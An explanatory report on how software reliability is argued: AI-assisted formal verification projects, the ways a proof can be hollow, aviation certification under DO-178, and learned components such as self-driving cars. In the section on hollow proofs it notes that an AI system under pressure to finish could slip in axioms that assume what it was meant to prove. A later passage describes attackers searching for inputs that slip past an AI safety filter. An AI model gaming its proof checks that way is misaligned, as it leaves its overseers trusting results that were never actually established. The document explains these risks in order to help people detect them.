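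Engineers can test the trusted base even though they cannot prove it correct. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for the proofs, called certificates, that accompany BPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. After proving the checker correct, its developers ran it on about 64 million deliberately corrupted certificates. It never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same tests exposed five bugs in an existing checker for the same job. They checked an assumption of the proof, that the compiled C code running in real memory behaves as it does in the model.

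### What a proof adds to a reliability figure

Bloomfield and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the chance of failure of x + y − xy, where x is the doubt about the trusted base and y is the claimed failure probability. A proof sets y to zero, which leaves a bound of x. With 99% confidence in the trusted base, that bound is one in a hundred, however long the proof is.

A proof can let testing lower that bound much faster. If the proof raises an assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults from 95% to 99%, the failure-free testing needed to reach 10^-7 per hour falls from 190,000 hours to about 37,000, which 100 copies running in parallel could complete in a little over two weeks. A team that has finished its proof may therefore gain more from carefully reviewing the trusted base than from extra months of testing.

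The 99% is hard to justify. Csmith tested the verified part of CompCert for a long time without breaking it, which is good evidence for CompCert but little evidence for a proof that a new team completed last month with a new machine model. The resulting figure also covers only the failures that the specification rules out.

### How AI has changed the cost

Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that only small and unusually important programs were verified. Language models now do much of this work. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

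Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, describe how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that stops code from changing data while other code is relying on it. The verification came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

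*Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) describes a similar project. The researchers wrote every definition, theorem statement and proof outline by hand, then used AI tools to fill in the steps of a paper proof of roughly 100 pages. GPT-6 Astra turned the paper proof into more than 55,000 lines of Rocq in about two weeks. That time doesn't include the work on the paper proof, in which the researchers had already resolved most of the conceptual difficulties.

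AI-written proofs also tend to be very long. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, or 240 lines of proof per line of code, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4. Some of the difference is because the xv6 proof reasons about individual machine instructions, which is more tedious than reasoning about C. The length hardly matters to a reader, who can rely on the proof assistant to check every line.

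### Crash-freedom for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, in which the company and Theorem, a verification start-up, used Claude to turn existing fuzz tests into theorems. The tests came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which tests open-source software by feeding programs huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library being tested.

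The theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program is proven to exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could try only a negligible share of them. The project took a few weeks.

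Claude also found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of them, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library before proving it correct, the proof applies to the repaired version, not to the copies already installed.

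The model covers a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory. Real programs often run several threads, load their libraries at startup and run on other chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most memory errors do not depend on the type of processor, so the proofs are strong evidence that the source code is sound, but they do not yet guarantee that the program on a user's laptop is.

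Freedom from crashes is also a weak property. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. Claude proved stronger properties in two other cases. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves.

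That formal description could itself be wrong, so the team compared the new interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, which leaves about 850 programs on which the two disagreed. OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases. A developer who replaced CPython with the new interpreter would need to know about those cases, and the proof alone would not have revealed them.

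### Security proofs for Signal

Google DeepMind tried to prove a much richer property of a narrower piece of software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified compiled code from libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One AI agent writes the specification with a person's guidance. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it satisfies the specification people approved.

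The theorems cover the handshake that sets up a conversation and the mechanism that keeps changing its keys. The properties proved include forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

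EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the verified program as a small command-line tool, linked with libsignal, that handles conversations between two people. The proofs don't cover key generation, so if a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though all the theorems would still be true.

The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography works. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. DeepMind used this approach to show that the handshake stays secret even from a future attacker with a quantum computer. The computational proofs are more realistic. They consider an attacker with an ordinary computer and show that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks, such as a cipher. Those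 building blocks have not been proved secure, but cryptographers have good reason to think they are, because decades of attacks have failed.

The team also tested whether its specification was strong enough to rule out real bugs. It put two old bugs back into copies of the program, and the agents proved that each buggy copy violated one of the symbolic theorems.

### Counting the lines

Reports of these projects disagree about the size of the proofs. For Signal, the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines", while the technical paper published the same day gives about 6.5 million. The paper's more precise figure is the one to use, and it is consistent with the announcement's. For the 123 libraries, OpenNET gives about 180 million lines in total and about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.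 *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion. At 600,000 lines each, 239 programs would come to 143 million, so OpenNET's total is much more plausible for the finished proofs.

| Project | Subject of the proof | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Rust borrow checker | An algorithm and its implementation | Over 55,000 | 2 weeks, after a 100-page paper proof |
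| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled entry points | About 180 million | A few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code | One compiled program using libsignal | About 6.5 million | 4 weeks |

The size of the trusted base is the more useful number for judging a guarantee. AlphaProof Code's 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. An error in the specifications or machine description could make a theorem worthless without causing any proof to fail.

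### Keles's objection

Alperen Keles, a programmer and researcher who is optimistic about verification, argues that people trust the phrase "formally verified" too much. Anyone can easily check a bug report by running the failing input. People don't need to review the proof itself, but they do need to review its definitions, its machine model and the proof assistant. Because a proof covers every input, one mistake in those parts can undermine all of it.

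Researchers used to review specifications without being asked. Verifying seL4 or CompCert took years, other experts studied the results and built on them, and a team that had proved something trivial would have damaged its reputation. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of verified software by perhaps a thousand, but the number of experts who can read the specifications has not grown as much. He would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have developers say which properties of which program they proved and list what they trusted.

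Proving facts about compiled code answers part of this objection, because the compiler and the description of the programming language no longer have to be trusted. One processor model also works for programs in every language, so reviewers can concentrate on it. Leip adds that the processor model and the proof assistant need to be checked only once, and that the statements about each new program are much shorter than its proof.

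The processor model can still be very large. Leip's team proved a property of a complete program on x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. The routine selected from the standard C library for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simpler library that Anthropic used on RISC-V. The x86 theorem also assumes one specific processor, and that the program always gets the memory it requests from Linux. The theorem still holds if the program crashes during startup, before its main part begins. Leip states these conditions openly, which is the kind of disclosure Keles wants.

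Proofs about compiled code don't answer the rest of the objection, because somebody still has to decide what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from inside the industry, make the same point in *The proof is in the spec*. They say that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs. The company's engineers made the trusted base easier to review by putting each theorem in English beside its Lean version.

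Keles is right about where the remaining risk lies, but specifications can be checked. DeepMind did this by restoring old bugs, and Anthropic by comparing a formal description with real software. Both checks produce evidence, and outsiders can repeat them, but neither can show that a specification is complete. Some software has no complete specification, and Keles gives the user interface as an example. There is also no complete specification for most of what people want from a learned component, such as recognising a pedestrian.

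### How to recognise a hollow proof

A proof can pass every mechanical check and still give almost no assurance, most commonly because the property it proves is too easy to satisfy. For example, if the specification of the absolute-value function said only that the result is never negative, a function that always returned zero would meet it. A reader can test for this problem by checking whether the theorem would also hold for an obviously useless program.

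Contradictory assumptions have the same effect and are harder to see. A theorem that covers only inputs both above five and below three is true of any program, because no such inputs exist. Developers can rule this out by showing that at least one realistic input satisfies all the assumptions.

A proof file can also compile without proving the intended statement, as *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, warns. Lean lets users add new axioms and redefine notation, so an AI system under pressure to finish could assume what it is supposed to prove. AXLE's verification tool rejects any axiom outside a list of three standard ones, but it does not rebuild the whole proof from scratch, so it could miss a file that adds unchecked statements to Lean's memory. Stricter tools such as Comparator are designed to catch such files, and a developer who publishes an important proof should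 use one.

A wrong machine model is harder for an outsider to detect, but it helps to check that the processor, operating system, libraries and exact program version in the theorem match those in use. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, gives a good example of disclosure for a proof about a zkVM called SP1. Its list of trusted items includes the Sail model of RISC-V, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements. A developer who cannot produce such a list probably does not know what the proof depends on.

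Some attacks exploit behavior that the proof's model leaves out. Suppose a program checks an eight-character password from left to right and stops at the first wrong character. It accepts the right password and rejects every other, so it satisfies the obvious specification. But a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who can measure the time can work out the password one character at a time. With 95 possible characters, that takes at most 760 guesses instead of up to 6.6 × 10^15.

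No theorem about the program's answers would reveal this leak, because the model does not include time. seL4's confidentiality proofs also leave out timing leaks. Engineers can account for timing, for instance by proving that a program's sequence of instructions and memory accesses never depends on a secret. Even then, the proof assumes that the time the processor takes to run an instruction does not depend on the data, and only the chip's manufacturer can promise that.

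## How aircraft systems are certified, and what one in a billion means

Regulators certify airliners even though nobody has proved their software correct, and nobody could test it for the billions of hours needed to show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. They rely on an analysis that starts with what could go wrong on the aircraft and ends with a list of tasks for the programmers. The 10^-9 figure is used early in this analysis to limit how often dangerous conditions may arise on the aircraft, and nobody measures it for the software.

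### From a hazard to a software level

On a fly-by-wire airliner, for example, a program called the pitch control law turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if this function stopped, worked wrongly, or acted without a command. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a malfunction is often more serious than a loss of function. A pilot who loses the normal control law may still have a simpler backup, but may have no time to use it if a malfunction makes the elevators force the nose down near the ground.

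The engineers then grade each failure condition by its effect. The classes and probabilities below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The software levels come from DO-178, the industry's guidance on airborne software. Rushby counted the objectives at each level in the 1992 edition, DO-178B. The current edition, DO-178C, keeps the same five levels.

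| Effect of the failure condition | Class | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | About 10^-9 | A | 66 |
| Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Hazardous | About 10^-7 | B | 65 |
| Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Major | About 10^-5 | C | 57 |
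| Slight loss of safety margin | Minor | About 10^-3 | D | 28 |
| None | No safety effect | No limit | E | None |

An unwanted nose-down command near the ground is catastrophic. Designers must show that it will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure can cause it, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated rate of 3 × 10^-9 per flight hour can still pass, because the FAA allows a factor of three for imprecise data.

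The ban on single failures forces designers to add redundancy. Suppose one computer calculates the elevator command, and a second checks it and disconnects the first if they disagree. The first computer produces a dangerous command once in a million hours, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the checker has already failed without anyone noticing. The rate at which dangerous commands reach the elevators is then

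10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The FAA gives the same numbers as an example of a balance it accepts only after designers have shown that they cannot practically eliminate the hidden failure. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so engineers must look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or a fire that reaches both computers.

### Why the software has no number

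If both computers run the same flawed control law, they will make the same mistake at the same time, and the multiplication above does not account for this. The FAA defines a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an "error", which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Safety analysts consider errors but don't assign them a probability.

Manufacturers know roughly how often a given sensor or circuit board breaks because they have records of many identical parts. For design errors, there is no agreed way to calculate a rate, according to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for this kind of software. In the mailing-list exchange *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, which includes Spriggs (2015), the engineer Mike Ellims recalled learning from the heads of an FAA certification panel that they left software failure rates out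 of certification because they did not believe anyone could calculate them reliably. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the written guidance.

The calculation therefore treats the software as if it never fails. Levy and Perl's requirement that flight control have a failure probability of at most 10^-9 per hour applies to the whole function. Nobody has shown that the code inside it meets that figure.

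The FAA accepts "development assurance" instead of a number for systems too complex to test exhaustively. Development assurance is planned work to find and correct errors, and more severe hazards require more of it. Our control law can contribute to a catastrophic condition, so its software is Level A.

### What Level A requires

DO-178C leaves programmers free to choose how they write the software. It sets objectives, and the developer must produce evidence for each of them.

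Much of that evidence concerns tracing. Suppose a system requirement limits the nose to 30 degrees above the horizon. At Level A, the developer must link this requirement to a high-level software requirement, then to a low-level requirement detailed enough to program from, and then to the source code (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). The links continue to the test cases and their results. The links must also work backwards, so a line of code that no requirement explains is a certification finding even if it works properly. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that nobody can trace the learned parameters of a neural network in this way, which is why aviation bodies are drafting separate rules for learned components.

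Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Level A uses a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the control law applies its 30-degree limit only if the aircraft is airborne and at least one of two sensors is working. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

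| Airborne | Main sensor working | Backup sensor working | Limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the aircraft is airborne, the bottom two only in the backup sensor, and the first and third only in the main sensor. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

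The testers must write these tests from the requirements and only then measure which parts of the code the tests reached. Rushby explains that if the tests miss a branch, the requirements may be too vague to produce a test for it, or the code may contain something nobody asked for. A team that wrote its tests by reading the code could reach full coverage without discovering either problem.

For some objectives, somebody outside the development team must do the checking, and *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) notes that higher levels require more independence. The FAA leaves much of the oversight to designated engineering representatives, whom it approves but the companies employ. Rushby acknowledges the obvious objection to having company employees do this. The argument in favour is that they know the system better than an outside inspector could, and that the FAA could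 not supply nearly as many reviewers itself.

None of this work produces a failure rate. The permitted probabilities of the failure conditions behind Levels A and B differ by a factor of 100, but in DO-178B the two levels differ by one objective, MC/DC, and by the amount of independent checking. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence that software is correct should justify claiming that it fails less often.

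Rushby, building on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, proposes that the evidence raises the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from this probability as its prior. Rushby calls such software "perfect", a stricter standard than correctness. A fuel management program is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as its requirements describe, but it is perfect only if it always keeps the engines supplied with fuel and the aircraft balanced. An assessor might think Level A software is more likely to be perfect than Level B software.

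*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) presents this as the first scientific explanation of how aviation certification works. The explanation still lacks the probabilities. One suggestion is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of the flaws those objectives target.

### Where 10^-9 comes from

The billion-hour figure dates from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every such condition proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 and gave each an equal share:

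10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. Rushby also derives the figure from the requirement that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they accumulate about 10^7 hours. Dividing one failure by 10^7 hours and by 100 conditions again gives 10^-9 per hour.

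Today's fleets are much larger. Bloomfield and Rushby put the lifetime total for a modern type at 10^8 to 10^9 flights, averaging about 90 minutes. If an aircraft type had 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, its fleet would have between 15 and 150 catastrophic failures on average. The fleet would then meet the numerical limit but not the definition in words.

The FAA avoids this contradiction by limiting how it uses the number. It applies the probabilities only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and states that the probabilities are not accident-rate goals or expectations. A calculated probability of 10^-9 is also not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. The agency has kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

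### What the accident record includes

Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported something similar for aircraft destroyed in passenger service, when more than 22,000 certified jets were flying. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, ten years without such a crash would amount to 660 million hours. By the 3/t rule, the rate of crashes from failed software would be below about 4.5 × 10^-9 per flight hour, with 95% confidence. That is well below the 10^-7 allowed for all systems on an aircraft, but it is an average over many designs and is weak evidence about any new design.

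The safety record also reflects pilots' ability to recover from software faults. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up without warning near Perth, Australia, because a software fault led its air data unit to resume using a sensor that had already failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, so the event counts as an incident rather than a crash. Daniels worries that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. If they are, the same software faults would cause more accidents.

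The aviation industry is also unusually good at learning from faults. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents as well as accidents, investigators look for underlying causes, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct a fault or work around it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

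This works partly because aircraft change slowly. Rushby notes that new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart and that a few experienced companies build most of the systems. DO-178 had only four editions in its first three decades. A falling accident rate doesn't by itself show that software errors have become rarer, because software has also prevented other kinds of accidents. For example, improved ground proximity warnings have largely ended crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths.

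### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a function called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified. Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among "system failures", in which components that work as specified combine to cause a disaster. The crashes are therefore consistent with the claim that no airliner has crashed because DO-178 software failed, if "failed" means that the software did not meet its requirements.

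Boeing had made the mistake earlier, when it classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass. American investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Meeting more software objectives would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed more thoroughly that the code matched an unsafe requirement.

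The calculation includes no probability for pilot errors, just as it includes none for software errors, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one. An analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. After the crashes, Congress told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of pilot response times. The 2024 guidance also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

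The Boeing 737 MAX fleet had made roughly 500,000 flights and had two crashes before regulators grounded it. That is four crashes per million flights, or about 2.7 × 10^-6 per hour if flights average 90 minutes. The limit for a catastrophic condition is 10^-9 per hour, so the crash rate was about 2,700 times the limit.

An earlier accident had the same pattern. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, and its software delayed some of the braking systems because the wheels did not yet meet the specified conditions for being on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Daniels cites it from a catalogue of computer-related incidents, in most of which the software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen situation. The claim about DO-178 software is therefore true but narrow, because it excludes errors in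 the requirements, which were behind most of these incidents.

### A reactor and a driverless metro

The protection software at Sizewell B needs a failure probability of only 10^-3 per demand, because the station also has a second protection system built from hard-wired logic, with no software that could share the same fault. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* gives an example of a nuclear safety goal: no release of radioactivity in 10,000 years of operation. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, a protection system at 10^-3 would fail about once in 1,000 years, so other protections would have to reduce the risk of a release by another factor of ten.

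The driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, relies much more on proof. Train control of this kind belongs at SIL 4, which means fewer than 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour. The supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers turn a specification into code step by step and prove that each step preserves the required properties. The project produced about 86,000 lines of Ada code and 27,800 proofs, about 92% of which were completed automatically. The developers reported no bugs in the proved software during later testing or the first nine years of service. As in aviation, though, the hourly figure mainly describes hardware failures.

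A reactor can shut down and a train can brake when a check fails, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Its control law has to keep working safely after a fault, which is harder to specify and verify than stopping.

### Does the process produce the reliability?

Levy and Perl credit DO-178 with aviation's safety record. Rushby agrees, but more cautiously. He thinks the process probably works because its requirements draw on experience and companies apply them diligently, but that safety culture and conservatism may also contribute. The incident catalogue partly supports this view. If the software in most incidents met its requirements, the process appears to be good at making code match requirements, which is its stated purpose.

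Daniels calls the record "comforting and surprising", because no public data show how many defects remain at any level or which objectives matter. In one of the few published comparisons, Andy German used static analysis to check software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. His analysis covers only one aircraft, and an anomaly in the code does not necessarily cause a failure in flight, but the result does not support the idea that Level A software fails 100 times less often than Level B software.

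Daniels proposed an experiment to fill part of the gap. One team would verify an existing program, such as the OpenSSL security library, to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. The results would show what each level adds, but not how often the remaining defects would cause a failure.

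The record is good evidence that the whole regime works, but weak evidence that the software objectives would work alone. An industry that adopted DO-178C but released a new version of its software every month, without aviation's incident reporting or trained crews, could not expect the same results. Daniels quotes Rushby's concern that even within aviation, outsourcing may erode the experience and safety culture that helped keep aircraft software safe.

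## Checking whether those assumptions hold for learned systems in the open world

Verified software, airliners, the Sizewell B reactor and Line 14 of the Paris metro all owe part of their reliability to favourable conditions. The table lists six of these conditions and shows whether each still holds when a component learns its behaviour from data and works in an open world, such as a city street.

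| Condition | Where it held | With a learned component in an open world |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | Engineers proved Line 14's safety software against one | Fails for recognising objects, survives for limits on what the vehicle may do |
| A bounded environment | Metro trains run on their own track | Survives in part: a company can choose the streets and the weather, but not everything that appears there |
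| A design people can inspect | Level A aircraft software links every line of code to a requirement | Fails for the learned parameters, survives for the ordinary code around them |
| Slow change | New generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart | Usually fails, because new situations call for retraining |
| Nobody searching for failures | Sensors and circuit boards break at random | Fails for any system that strangers can reach |
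| Honest incident reports | Airlines report incidents as well as accidents | Survives if regulators require reports and companies publish their mileage |

A system can be safe without meeting these conditions, but each unmet condition makes it harder to justify a claim of extremely high reliability before the system has a long record of use.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" is hard to specify

Arithmetic defines the correct output of the absolute-value function for every input, but nobody can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The National Academies describe the same difficulty with specifying that an image contains a car.

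Engineers could tighten the requirement by requiring the system to detect, within a fifth of a second, any person who is at least half visible and less than 60 metres away. This specifies the distance and the time but doesn't define "person". The system will encounter children in dinosaur costumes, people on skateboards and life-size figures on bus advertisements. In practice, people decide such cases by labelling example pictures, so the data set becomes the specification. The data set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Some of its labels are also wrong.

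The word "every" is also a problem, because a distant person on a rainy night may produce an image that nobody could identify, and no classifier can be right about all such images. A requirement on the vehicle's behaviour is more realistic. For example, the car should slow down as it approaches an object that its vision system cannot identify from 100 metres away. A rule against hitting any solid object doesn't require the system to identify the object, which is one reason to add an emergency-braking guard, although the guard still has to sense the object.

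### When the surroundings change

A measured failure rate is an average over many situations. If situation i makes up a share pᵢ of use, and the system fails in it with probability fᵢ, the overall failure probability is

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a million in good conditions and one in a thousand on rainy nights. If rainy nights account for 0.1% of its encounters with pedestrians, it misses about two in a million overall. If the company expands to a wetter city and the share rises to 10%, the same software misses about 100 in a million, fifty times the earlier rate.

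Ordinary programs have this problem too, but learned components are especially prone to it. According to the National Academies, training tends to reduce overall error in exchange for worse performance on rare cases, and a new environment can make those cases common. This often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital with very different patients. The standard theory of machine learning offers little help here because it assumes a single, unchanging distribution of inputs.

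A company that has measured the failure rate in each situation can recalculate its average failure rate before it expands, but only for situations someone thought to list. Novelty detectors are meant to flag unlisted situations by comparing each new object with the known types. However, a network learns only the features it needs for its task, so the detector may miss a new object that differs in some other way.

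Developers can also restrict a self-driving car to an operational design domain, a stated set of roads, speeds and weather conditions. The car then has to recognise when it has left that domain. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but detecting fog may require a camera and another learned component. If the car meets fog on one trip in a thousand, and its fog detector misses 1% of those cases, it will drive on through fog on one trip in 100,000, which is far too often to support a claim of extremely high reliability.

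### Hidden rules and frequent updates

Researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as important evidence for a bear. In conventional code, a reviewer could find and delete the line that tests for snow, but a neural network has no such line because its rules are spread across its parameters. Tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision can expose some of these shortcuts, but the National Academies call these tools labour-intensive.

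Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer fault tolerance to relying on the prevention of faults inside learned components. With fault tolerance, other parts of the system detect an error and correct it before it does harm. They point out that this depends on well-defined safety requirements, because without them the system cannot recognise an error. A poor specification therefore weakens fault tolerance as well as the learned component.

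Learned systems also need to change more often than aircraft do. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, developers have to collect pictures of it, retrain the perception system and perhaps change how the car plans its path. Each update makes the system's earlier record weaker evidence of its reliability. Freezing the software would avoid this, but the record would still become less relevant as the streets changed.

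### Attackers

An average failure rate is misleading when an attacker can choose the inputs, because the attacker can supply a failing one every time. Suppose a filter on an AI system lets through one dangerous request in a billion. An attacker who tries 1,000 random dangerous requests a second would find a failure in about 12 days on average, and a directed search could be much faster. The attacker can then repeat that request, and the filter will fail each time. If the attacker publishes the request, other people can use it against every copy of the filter.

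Physical systems can be attacked too, and researchers have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects. The important questions are whether a failing input exists and how much work it takes to find one. We cannot answer either question by testing on ordinary use or counting miles driven in ordinary traffic. A proof can rule out failing inputs for the property and the model it covers.

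### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no marked crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the classifications and predictions that the driving system made as the car approached her at about 44 miles an hour.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
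|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
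| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her in good time, so in one sense the car met the requirement to detect every pedestrian, but the software then failed to predict her path correctly. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either stationary or moving along the next lane.

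The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside marked crosswalks.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the system allowed, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact. The system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

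A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left the car enough room to stop. It was still 243 feet away, and braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in about 140 feet.

The harm came from the constant switching between labels, combined with hand-written rules that worked only if the label stayed the same. A test that scored each classification separately could easily have missed this danger, because calling a person with a bicycle a "bicycle" looks like a small mistake when the car has to avoid both. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during road tests, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

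After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Aviation regulators can require such repairs. At the time, even safety self-assessments were voluntary for companies testing driverless cars, and the NTSB recommended making them mandatory.

### Waymo's record

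Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash count with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below come from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
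|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

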